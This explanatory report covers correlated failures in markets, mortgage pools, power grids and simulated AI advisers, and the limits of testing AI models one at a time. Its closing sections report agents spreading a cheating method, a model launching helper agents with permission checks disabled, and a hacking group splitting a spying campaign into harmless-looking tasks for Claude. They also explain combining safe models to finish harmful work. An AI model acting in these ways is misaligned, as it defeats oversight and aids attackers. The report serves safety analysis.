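The joint report blames the large sale and the nervous market in which it took place. Waddell & Reed, which later emerged as the seller, disagreed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall, and that the price had risen during its trade. The official timeline partly supports this, since the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause came and sold them while the market was recovering. The order may well have set off the fall, but its size and selling rule were not enough to keep prices falling once buyers had returned.

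The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but that their response to the selling made it worse. The published version is more cautious about cause and effect, though it reports that high-frequency traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price fell further. They may have contributed even if they were trading as usual, because habits that are harmless in a calm market can do damage when there are few other buyers.

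Five years after the crash, US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Its complaint alleged that his program had kept close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini price for more than two hours before the crash. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, alleged that his orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell and that he made about $879,000 that day.

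Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed settlement that CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). His admission establishes that he manipulated the price that day, but it is weak evidence of how much of the crash he caused.

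Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the 2010 flash crash. His offers stood several price levels away from the best available price, and they found little or no relationship between offers that far away and later price movements. They acknowledge that he might have had an indirect effect, if other traders' programs reacted to his offers by leaving the market. Either way, an order that nobody accepts can affect the price only through how others respond to it. Replaying Sarao's program against recorded prices would have shown orders appearing and disappearing, with no effect on anyone.

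Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen point to a failure in the links between markets. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally keep prices in line and let a seller in one market reach buyers in others. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that prices for the same assets drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in a market cut off from other buyers. They describe their evidence as suggestive. If they are right, the links between markets carried the fall into shares, but the loss of those links also left sellers with fewer buyers.

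These explanations can be true together, and one event is not enough to measure how much each factor contributed. For testing, it matters that none of the suspected actions could have produced a crash without a particular response from other traders.

### Funds with the same holdings in August 2007

Traders can also harm one another over several days by owning the same assets. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered record losses. They bought shares their models favoured and bet against others, so that market-wide rises and falls would largely cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that at least one large portfolio of this kind had to be sold quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then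 had to sell too, which moved prices further.

Borrowing makes this chain reaction stronger. In a simplified example, a fund has $100 million of its own money and $800 million of shares, and its lender limits its holdings to eight times its own money. If another fund's sales push the shares down by 1%, the holdings are worth $792 million and the fund's own money falls to $92 million. It may now hold only $736 million of shares, so it must sell $56 million worth, about 7% of its holdings. These sales put the same pressure on the next fund.

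The limit protects the lender and looks sensible for each fund alone. A test of one fund's strategy on past prices would also have treated price falls as external, but in August 2007 they probably came from other funds using the same strategy. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that the funds had no formal connection, so an inspector looking for contracts or loans between them would have found none.

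Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo had to infer this account from fund returns and simulated portfolios. Using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2011) later estimated that there was a brief sell-off on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also concluded that some firms that usually stood ready to buy and sell stopped doing so from 8 August. If so, the funds lost buyers when they most needed them, as the E-mini's sellers did three years later.

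### Mortgage ratings and one assumption

Home loans can default together even though no borrower influences another. Coval, Jurek and Stafford used an example with two bonds to show how correlation can make a seemingly safe claim on them risky. In a larger pool, a small correlation is enough to make such a claim risky.

Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest claim loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If defaults are independent, the claim loses money about once in 27,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 23% chance of default in a slump and a 3% chance otherwise. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5% (0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3%). The correlation between any two defaults is only about 0.08, but the claim now loses money almost 10% of the time.

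An analyst who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 2,500. To correct the estimate, the analyst would need to know how often slumps occur and how many borrowers would default in one, which better data on individual borrowers would not provide.

### AI advisers that share models and rules

AI could give many investors similar opinions and similar rules for selling. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Kohli built a simulated market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, decides how much of each to hold, checks the client's risk every day and trades at once. The agents' combined trades move prices, which affect their next decisions.

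Kohli first asks how many independent opinions such a market would contain. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

N = 1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

Here h is the share of the variation in advice that comes from each client's own circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all AI providers. H measures how concentrated the providers are, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a monopoly. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, so H was about 0.66. With h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48, N is about 2, so millions of clients would have opinions only as varied as those of two independent investors. If many equal providers shared the market, N would still rise only to about 3.5, because their models would tend to give similar advice.

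In Kohli's simulations, this lack of variety doesn't make market-wide crashes worse. Opinions about particular shares mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent prefers Apple to Ford, they all buy Apple and sell Ford, but they don't sell the whole market. A market-wide sell-off requires most agents to reduce their total holdings at the same time, and two common safety rules make them do so. One cuts holdings when prices become more volatile, and the other halves them after a client has lost more than 15%.

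Kohli measures the danger by how far the agents themselves push down the share index in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5%, and 2.2% at 15%. It was roughly one and a half to two times as large as it would have been with older automated advisers, which had the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month. The index's ordinary volatility hardly changed, rising from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% with the largest group. A regulator watching ordinary volatility would miss the risk, and so, probably, would someone who relied on ten years of records from the hundred systems.

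The remedies Kohli tested follow the same pattern. Each safety rule protects the client who has it, but giving so many clients the same rule creates the danger. Dividing the clients equally among ten providers left market-wide selling almost unchanged. Varying the agents' safety rules reduced it by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining those two measures with a cap on the agents' total trading in a rush reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

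Concentration still matters if one provider fails. When Kohli simulated false bad news reaching only the dominant provider's agents, prices fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the number of providers made little difference.

The evidence that concentration causes crowding is weaker than Kohli's summary suggests. Moving to ten equal providers reduced crowding in individual shares by only about 1% in the main case and 5% when agents acted more strongly on their opinions. Making advice more personal reduced it by 10% and 15% in the same two cases. Agreement among the models seems to matter more than the number of companies selling them, which fits the finding that language models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

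The size of the effect is uncertain because Kohli's agents are simple programs rather than language models, and because the simulated market has no other traders who might buy cheap shares or sell ahead of the agents. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they had sold early and started buying again before the market reached it.

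Central banks and international bodies have worried mostly about herding and dependence on a few providers. Kohli cites such warnings from the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund in 2024, and from the Bank of England in 2025. Across 240 simulated economies, however, provider concentration did not help predict market-wide selling. If the simulation is roughly right, supervisors who track only the providers' market shares would be watching a poor indicator. An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in economies that Kohli had not used to fit it. To calculate it, a supervisor would need totals from all the platforms, which no single firm has. The index also wouldn't detect other group effects, such as AI agents that learn to keep prices high together.

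### Do trading halts help?

A trading halt temporarily breaks the feedback between falling prices and further sales, whatever started it. The E-mini's five-second pause in 2010 is a popular example because the price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade, which gave buyers a chance to return before the next sale.

Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the recovery. As the crash began, the public record of trades in a large index fund started to run late, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label these trades as late. The recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The labels might have done little without the pause, but the pause's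 timing alone doesn't show that the pause would have been enough.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many shares kept falling after it. A market-wide circuit breaker covers all shares and stops trading when a broad index falls by a set amount. The first US threshold is now a fall of 7% in a day. It was higher in 2010, and the flash crash did not trigger the breaker.

Market-wide breakers can also backfire. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell while they still can, which makes the halt more likely. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. US breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and regulators left them in place. Neither case shows whether breakers make crashes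 worse, because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

Kohli's cap on the agents' combined trading is a milder kind of breaker. Used alone, it reduced the worst market-wide selling by 27% to 59%, depending on how strict it was, but the strictest version was active on more than half of all days. When the agents also had varied safety rules and traded more slowly, a moderate cap was active on only 0.7% of days. These figures may be too favourable to the cap, because Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and can't rush to sell when they see a limit approaching, as real traders can and AI agents that learn from experience might.

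## What do power-grid cascades show about planning for one failure at a time?

Planning for one failure at a time stops most equipment faults from becoming blackouts, but it doesn't protect a grid against failures that share a cause or happen before operators have recovered from the previous one. Engineers can calculate where power will flow after a line fails, but cascades in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 still cut off power to about 50 million people each.

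### How one lost line overloads the others

Electricity flows along every available path, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). When a line trips (disconnects), its power shifts almost instantly to the remaining lines. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it trips if it touches something below it or if a protective device called a relay disconnects it.

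Suppose three identical lines run side by side, and each can carry 65 units of power. If each carries 40, losing one leaves 60 on each of the other two, and the grid holds. If each carries 45, losing one leaves 67.5 on each of the others, so they trip as well and the customers lose power. The lines, their connections and the first fault are the same in both cases. Someone who inspected only the first line could not tell whether its failure would be harmless or would black out the whole area, because that depends on whether the total load exceeds 130, the most that two lines can carry.

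Protecting against a second failure requires much more spare capacity. For one remaining line to carry the whole load, the total could be no more than 65, so each line would normally run at a third of its capacity.

### The N-1 criterion and what it leaves out

The N-1 criterion requires planners to ensure that the grid can survive the loss of any one component. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), operators must always run the grid so that losing its most important line or generator would not push anything else past its emergency limits. After a failure, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid ready for the next one.

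The planner removes one component from a model of the whole grid and recalculates every flow. This is a better test than examining each part alone because it can reveal that losing one line would overload another. But the planner still considers the failures one at a time.

Planners usually stop at single failures partly because there are so many combinations to check. A grid with a thousand components has a thousand possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the results change with the load throughout the day. Planners do check some pairs, and operators in a few areas prepare for two simultaneous losses, for example where a single lightning strike could disable a tower that carries two lines.

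Ignoring the other pairs is reasonable if failures are independent and operators recover quickly. Suppose each of the thousand components fails about once in ten years, and that while any one is out, losing any of five others would start a cascade. If failures are independent and recovery takes 30 minutes, a dangerous second failure happens about once in 350 years. If recovery takes five hours, it happens about once in 35 years. But if 1% of failures also take out one of the five dangerous partners at the same moment, a dangerous double failure happens about once a year. As with stacked safeguards, a small share of failures with a common cause can account for nearly all of the risk.

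Hidden faults in protective equipment also link failures. A relay with the wrong setting may cause no trouble for years, until a nearby failure changes the current or voltage it measures and the relay disconnects a healthy line or power plant. An N-1 study that assumes every relay has the correct setting will not predict this second outage.

The Task Force warned that when several failures occur in one area, they are "likely to be interdependent rather than random". The blackout it investigated involved a common cause, a slow response and a misleading relay measurement.

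### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in the network of FirstEnergy, a utility that served the Cleveland and Akron area. At 2:14 p.m., the software that warned its operators of problems stopped working. The operators didn't notice, and kept treating the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well.

FirstEnergy's backup server didn't help. When the main server failed at 2:41, the stalled alarm program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The backup could protect against a broken computer, but not against a faulty program that both computers ran. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The technicians hadn't asked the operators whether the alarms were working.

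Over the next hour, FirstEnergy lost four major lines.

| Time (p.m.) | Line | Load when it tripped | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% of its rating | Contact with a tree |
| 3:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% of its rating | Contact with a tree |
| 3:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% of its emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
| 4:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Over 120% of its rating | A relay reacted to high current and low voltage |

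The investigators calculated that the grid still met the N-1 criterion just before the first line tripped, but not afterwards, because losing Hanna-Juniper would then have overloaded another line. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this, but Hanna-Juniper tripped after 26, so a company could have met the deadline and still acted too late. FirstEnergy wasn't trying to meet it, since there is no evidence that its operators knew about the first loss until after the blackout.

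The first three lines were all carrying less than their emergency limits when they failed, so overload alone doesn't explain the failures. Their common cause was that FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath the lines. It cleared vegetation every five years, which was normal for the industry. The failures also affected one another, because each loss put more current through the remaining lines, which then sagged further towards the trees.

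Other organisations were watching parts of the same grid, but they couldn't make up for what FirstEnergy's operators were missing. AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 2:32 to say that the Star-South Canton line had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't pursue it because they had seen no alarm. Software at MISO, the regional coordinator, couldn't analyse the developing problem between 3:05 and 3:41. AEP and PJM, another coordinator, studied possible failures but included too few of FirstEnergy's lines to foresee the effect of losing both Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper.

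From 3:39, the lower-voltage lines that had taken on the extra power also began to fail, and 16 of them eventually tripped. The Sammis-Star line was the last major route into the area from the south. No tree had touched it, but its relay measured high current and low voltage, which together normally indicate a short circuit, and disconnected the line. The cascade then spread far beyond Ohio, and within about six minutes the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands and customers had lost 61,800 megawatts (MW) of supply. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

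The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 2.4% of the load eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators didn't know they needed to. The alarm failure removed the recovery step that makes it safe to plan for one failure at a time, even though it didn't overload any line.

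### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025 spread through rising voltage instead of overloaded lines. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of this kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years.

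Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that equipment on an alternating-current grid stores in electric and magnetic fields. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage was. If their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. If a plant disconnected because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose further, which could disconnect other plants.

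Shortly after noon, power flows across the European grid began to oscillate. Operators reconnected lines and reduced exports, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. Then, between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this reduced the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr).

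| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that was absorbing 165 MVAr |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

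Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Full restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

An ordinary N-1 check could easily have missed the danger. Such checks calculate line flows and main-grid voltages after the grid has settled, but the relays measured voltages inside the plants or on the plants' side of a transformer. When the Granada transformer tripped, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), still below the usual European limit of 420 kV. Relay settings also made the plants more likely to disconnect than planners had reason to expect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants had relays set to trip at lower voltages than the rules required, and some relays tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

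The relays protected individual plants, but they also spread the cascade. Albustami and Taha simulated one severe disturbance on each of three test grids. With the relays active, 11, 4 and 17 further plants tripped. With the relays switched off, the voltage reached the tripping level at only 3, 1 and 1 plants, because the others kept absorbing reactive power. Removing the relays isn't a good remedy, since high voltage can damage equipment. When the plants adjusted their reactive power in response to voltage, which the expert panel also recommends, only 2, 0 and 1 tripped.

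Disconnecting customers, the standard emergency response, would have relieved the lines in Ohio. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal did disconnect customers, as designed, but the grid still collapsed. Albustami and Taha list disconnecting load among the changes that raised the voltage in the final minute. Designers had built those systems mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Spain also had shunt reactors, large devices that absorb reactive power, but about 42% of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Operators had to switch them on manually, which took too long to stop the cascade.

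Albustami and Taha argue that the weaknesses behind the cascade were visible beforehand, including the narrow gap between normal voltages and those at which plants disconnected. Planners could have looked for that kind of cascade, even though hardly anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of failures.

### How far does one failure spread?

Planners can't calculate every sequence of failures, but they can estimate how strongly failures tend to spread. Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer, used a branching process for this in a 2012 paper on utilities' records of line failures. If each failure causes r others on average, one initial failure leads to r in the next generation, r² in the one after that, and so on. When r is below 1, the average total, counting the initial failure, is

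1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, the average cascade has 2 failures in total, and at 0.95 it has 20. At 1 or above, the average is infinite in the model, though a real grid would run out of components.

The next table also gives the probabilities of short and long cascades. These probabilities hold if the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of random events.

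| Average further failures (r) | Average cascade size | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of at least 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 14% |

Even at r = 0.95, more than half of all cascades end after one or two failures, so an operator who has seen only a few faults could easily mistake a grid close to collapse for a fairly safe one.

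With enough records, an analyst can estimate r by sorting failures into generations according to when they happened. If 100 initial failures lead to 30 more, then 9, then 1, 40 of the 140 failures came after the initial ones, so r is 40/140, or about 0.29. The average cascade has 1.4 failures, as the formula predicts.

But a single average can hide the rare days when large cascades are likely. Suppose r is 0.3 for 99% of initial failures and 0.95 for the 1% that happen when the grid is under stress. The average cascade then has about 1.6 failures, so an analyst who assumes r is constant would estimate it at 0.38. Cascades of 20 or more failures are about 40 times as likely as that estimate implies. The three parallel lines are an extreme example, since one failure causes no others at a load of 40 and two others at a load of 45.

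The branching model also leaves out which lines fail and where their power goes. In *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network*, Dobson and colleagues (2015) argue that such approximations are better than no model when there isn't enough data or computing power for a more exact one.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Branching models can also include several kinds of failure, as in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014). Suppose a power grid depends on a communications network, which in turn needs electricity. Each failure causes an average of 0.5 others in its own network, so an analyst who studies either network alone finds an average cascade of 2 failures. If each failure also causes an average of 0.4 in the other network, the combined r is 0.9 and the average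 cascade has 10 failures. If that 0.4 rises to 0.5, the combined r reaches 1, even though each failure still causes an average of only 0.5 others in its own network.

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) found a more abrupt kind of collapse. In their model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disables their partners in the second. Losing those partners cuts other nodes off from the second network's main cluster, which disables their partners in the first, and so on.

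Large networks with random connections have a sharp threshold for collapse. If each node has an average of k links, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes remain after the initial removal, while two interdependent networks need more than about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the interdependent pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39%. Just before the collapse, about 31% of the nodes in each network still work. A slightly larger initial loss reduces this to almost none. After the same loss, a network that depended on no other would still have about 54% of its nodes in the main cluster.

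Dependence also means that strengthening each network separately could make the pair weaker. A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links, because those hubs hold it together. In the interdependent model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. For the same average number of links per node, interdependent networks are therefore more fragile when those links are distributed very unequally.

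This model is good evidence that dependence between networks can matter greatly, but poor evidence about how much damage a particular grid would suffer, because it tracks connections and doesn't calculate power flows. When a line fails in a real grid, its power can move to distant lines and overload them, even while every town remains connected to a power station.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this omission matters in single power networks. They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid and compared two measures of the damage from each: the number of connections lost between generators and other nodes, and the size of the blackout in a model that calculated power flows. The correlation between the two was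 only 0.477 overall, and 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that broke fewer than 10% of these connections caused very large blackouts.

The choice of model also changed which parts of the grid seemed most important to protect. An earlier study based on connections concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage. In the power-flow model, removing the ten most heavily loaded nodes blacked out 72% of the load on average, while removing the ten most lightly loaded blacked out 5%. Maps of connections still have some use, because averages over many simulations showed some similar trends in both kinds of model.

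The 2003 blackout also fits the interdependent model only loosely. In the model, a power node fails as soon as its partner does. But the power lines kept working when FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, almost two hours before the Sammis-Star line tripped. Without the software, operators could not respond to later faults.

Hines and colleagues modeled power flows with a common approximation that calculates how power divides among lines but not how voltages change. The approximation can represent a chain of overloads, but not the voltage cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

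### What engineers know about grids but not about AI agents

A grid engineer can use the impedances and loads of the other lines to calculate what will happen after a line trips. The impedances barely change from day to day, and lines don't learn about their neighbours and adapt. Nobody has comparable equations for AI agents. How strongly one agent affects another may depend on the task, the wording of a message and the models they use, and may change whenever a developer updates one of those models.

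Even known equations are of limited use without measurements. Albustami and Taha examined 185 possible disturbances on four test grids. When they knew the voltages inside the power plants to within 0.2% of the normal level, they could certify that 110 of the disturbances would cause no further trips. With the same physics but measurements from the main grid alone, they could not certify any.

Developers could disable or corrupt one agent at a time while the others keep working, much as grid planners remove one line from a model of the whole grid. They could also plant an error in one agent and count how many others repeat it to get a rough estimate of r. But testing one faulty agent at a time would miss a flaw that several agents share, and an r measured during easy work might be far too low for a busy or unusual day. Grid operators can also compare a line's load with its rating to see how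 close it is to overload, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an agent.

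## What do tests of one model at a time leave out?

Tests of one model at a time can measure what that model does in the situations its testers create, but not what it makes possible in combination with other models. They also cover only part of what other agents could lead it to do. Even thousands of test runs without a failure don't show whether a million copies would fail one by one or all at once.

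### What counts as the thing tested

A per-model evaluation is a safety test of one AI model, run apart from other AI systems. Developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish the results in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. During training, Anthropic also saved versions of the model, called snapshots, and made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless the card states otherwise, each result comes from a final snapshot of Fable or Mythos, so each assessment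 covers one snapshot with one set of safeguards.

Anthropic's policies also treat each model separately. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to regularly testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. A separate framework covers its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For Europe, Anthropic names its Irish company as the provider of its models, so a regulator knows whom to hold responsible for each one.

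Outside evaluators often work one model at a time too. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR also published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research across Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was a factor of about 1.9. A test of one model could not have produced that number, because the speed of a company's research depends on how its staff and its models work together.

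### Do system cards include tests of groups?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation claimed that AI models are hardly ever tested together. The two exceptions Anderson allowed were a set of basic tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, a contest in which AI agents run competing simulated businesses.

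Anthropic's cards support most of this claim. The July card for Opus 5 lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities tested. But the newsletter Natural20 reports that the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already included a test of agents working together. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, a model with helper agents scored 93.3%, more than any version that worked alone. So Anderson's list seems to have missed at least one test.

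The September card, published days after Anderson's article, includes two multi-agent tests in its chapter on capabilities. The alignment chapter covers subjects such as honesty, cooperation with misuse and the ability to evade safeguards, but none of its headings mentions groups of agents. Capability tests measure how much a team gets done, which matters for safety because a more capable team can do more harm. They don't measure whether the agents would copy one another's bad behaviour or hide it from people.

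One safety finding in that card does involve several agents. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled.

The claim may already be out of date for Anthropic's newest model. Mowshowitz discusses one section of the November card's alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that Anthropic has begun to treat group behaviour as a safety question. Anthropic's cards are not evidence for or against the claim as it applies to OpenAI or Google.

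Developers do study groups of agents outside their system cards. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which a way of cheating spread within 27 minutes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges that "we know very little about how [agents] behave in complex, real-world, multiagent environments".

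### What can go wrong in a group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, provides widely used terms for these risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, *New Report*, lists three main ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two delivery robots each wait for the other at a doorway. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate where they shouldn't, as when rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high together.

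A developer can't prevent all of these by making a model more cooperative. The doorway robots need to cooperate more and the pricing agents less, so the same score on a test of cooperativeness could be good for one use and bad for another.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. The examples in the table are made up.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
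|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | A seller's agent hides a fault from a buyer's agent |
| Network effects | A small change in the connections between agents greatly changes what the group does | One new link lets a false report reach every agent |
| Selection pressures | Competition and repeated training favour bad behaviour | Customers keep choosing the agent that cuts corners |
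| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in dangerous feedback loops | Two trading agents each sell because the other is selling |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't trust one another enough to cooperate, or use commitments to do harm | An agent makes a threat that it can't take back |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that are new in kind | Several narrow agents together carry out a plan that none could form alone |
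| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack them | A hijacked agent sends harmful instructions to the others |

Testers can look for some of these in a single agent. For instance, they could give the seller's agent a faulty product and a scripted buyer, and check whether it lies. But testing one agent can't reveal what a new link between agents would do, because the effect depends on the whole network.

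The taxonomy doesn't show how likely these harms are. When the report came out in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics in it had not yet emerged. It also warned that developers tested AI systems "in isolation" even though those systems would soon interact.

### How much of this have researchers tested?

A survey from around 2025 used the same three failure modes to sort published evaluations of groups of language-model agents. Its author searched Google Scholar by keyword and saved the top 500 results. OpenAI's o1 selected 85 of them, and the author read these and kept 29. Two more came from the papers' references and one from colleagues, bringing the total to 32.

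Of the 32 papers, 26 measured miscoordination, about half measured conflict, and only five measured collusion, with some papers measuring more than one. All five collusion papers used party games, such as Avalon, in which players on secret teams try to mislead each other. An agent that plays these games well can deceive others as part of a team. But the rules call for this deception, so playing well is weak evidence of whether the agent would collude against its developers' wishes.

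Few of the papers simulated the dangers that developers look for in single models. Three measured persuasion, one measured the ability to operate autonomously, and one measured AI research. None covered hacking or weapons development.

The survey probably missed some work. Google Scholar covers blog posts and other informal publications poorly, and the author checked o1's screening on only 30 papers. One person did all the sorting. The count predates the group experiments of 2026, so it is better evidence of what researchers had neglected by 2025 than of what they neglect now.

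### When the danger lies in a combination

A developer who rates one model's risk usually assumes that the danger comes from that model alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in 2024 that people could do harm by combining models that were each safe on their own. Spera's proof has the same structure, with harmless capabilities in place of safe models.

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps. A strong model could do all ten but refuses two because they are obviously harmful. A weak model with no safeguards can do those two but not the other eight. Tested separately, the strong model refuses the project and the weak model can't complete it. Both results are correct, but someone with access to both models can finish the project.

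The same model can be used both to divide up a harmful project and to carry out the pieces. Anderson recounts that a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude.

Testers can't try every combination of models, just as grid planners can't check every combination of failures. New releases also make old results less reliable. If someone releases a model next year that can do the two missing steps, the strong model will become more dangerous even though it hasn't changed.

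Developers could instead estimate how much their model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by testing people and a model together. In one exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the November card, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Such trials would also cover some combinations of models if participants could use the other models on the market, but testers would still need to repeat the trials as new models came out.

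### What other agents can lead one agent to do

Single-agent red-teaming is a search for harmful behaviour in one AI agent at a time. For the September card, Anthropic tested how its model responded to harmful requests in single messages and in longer conversations. It also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file.

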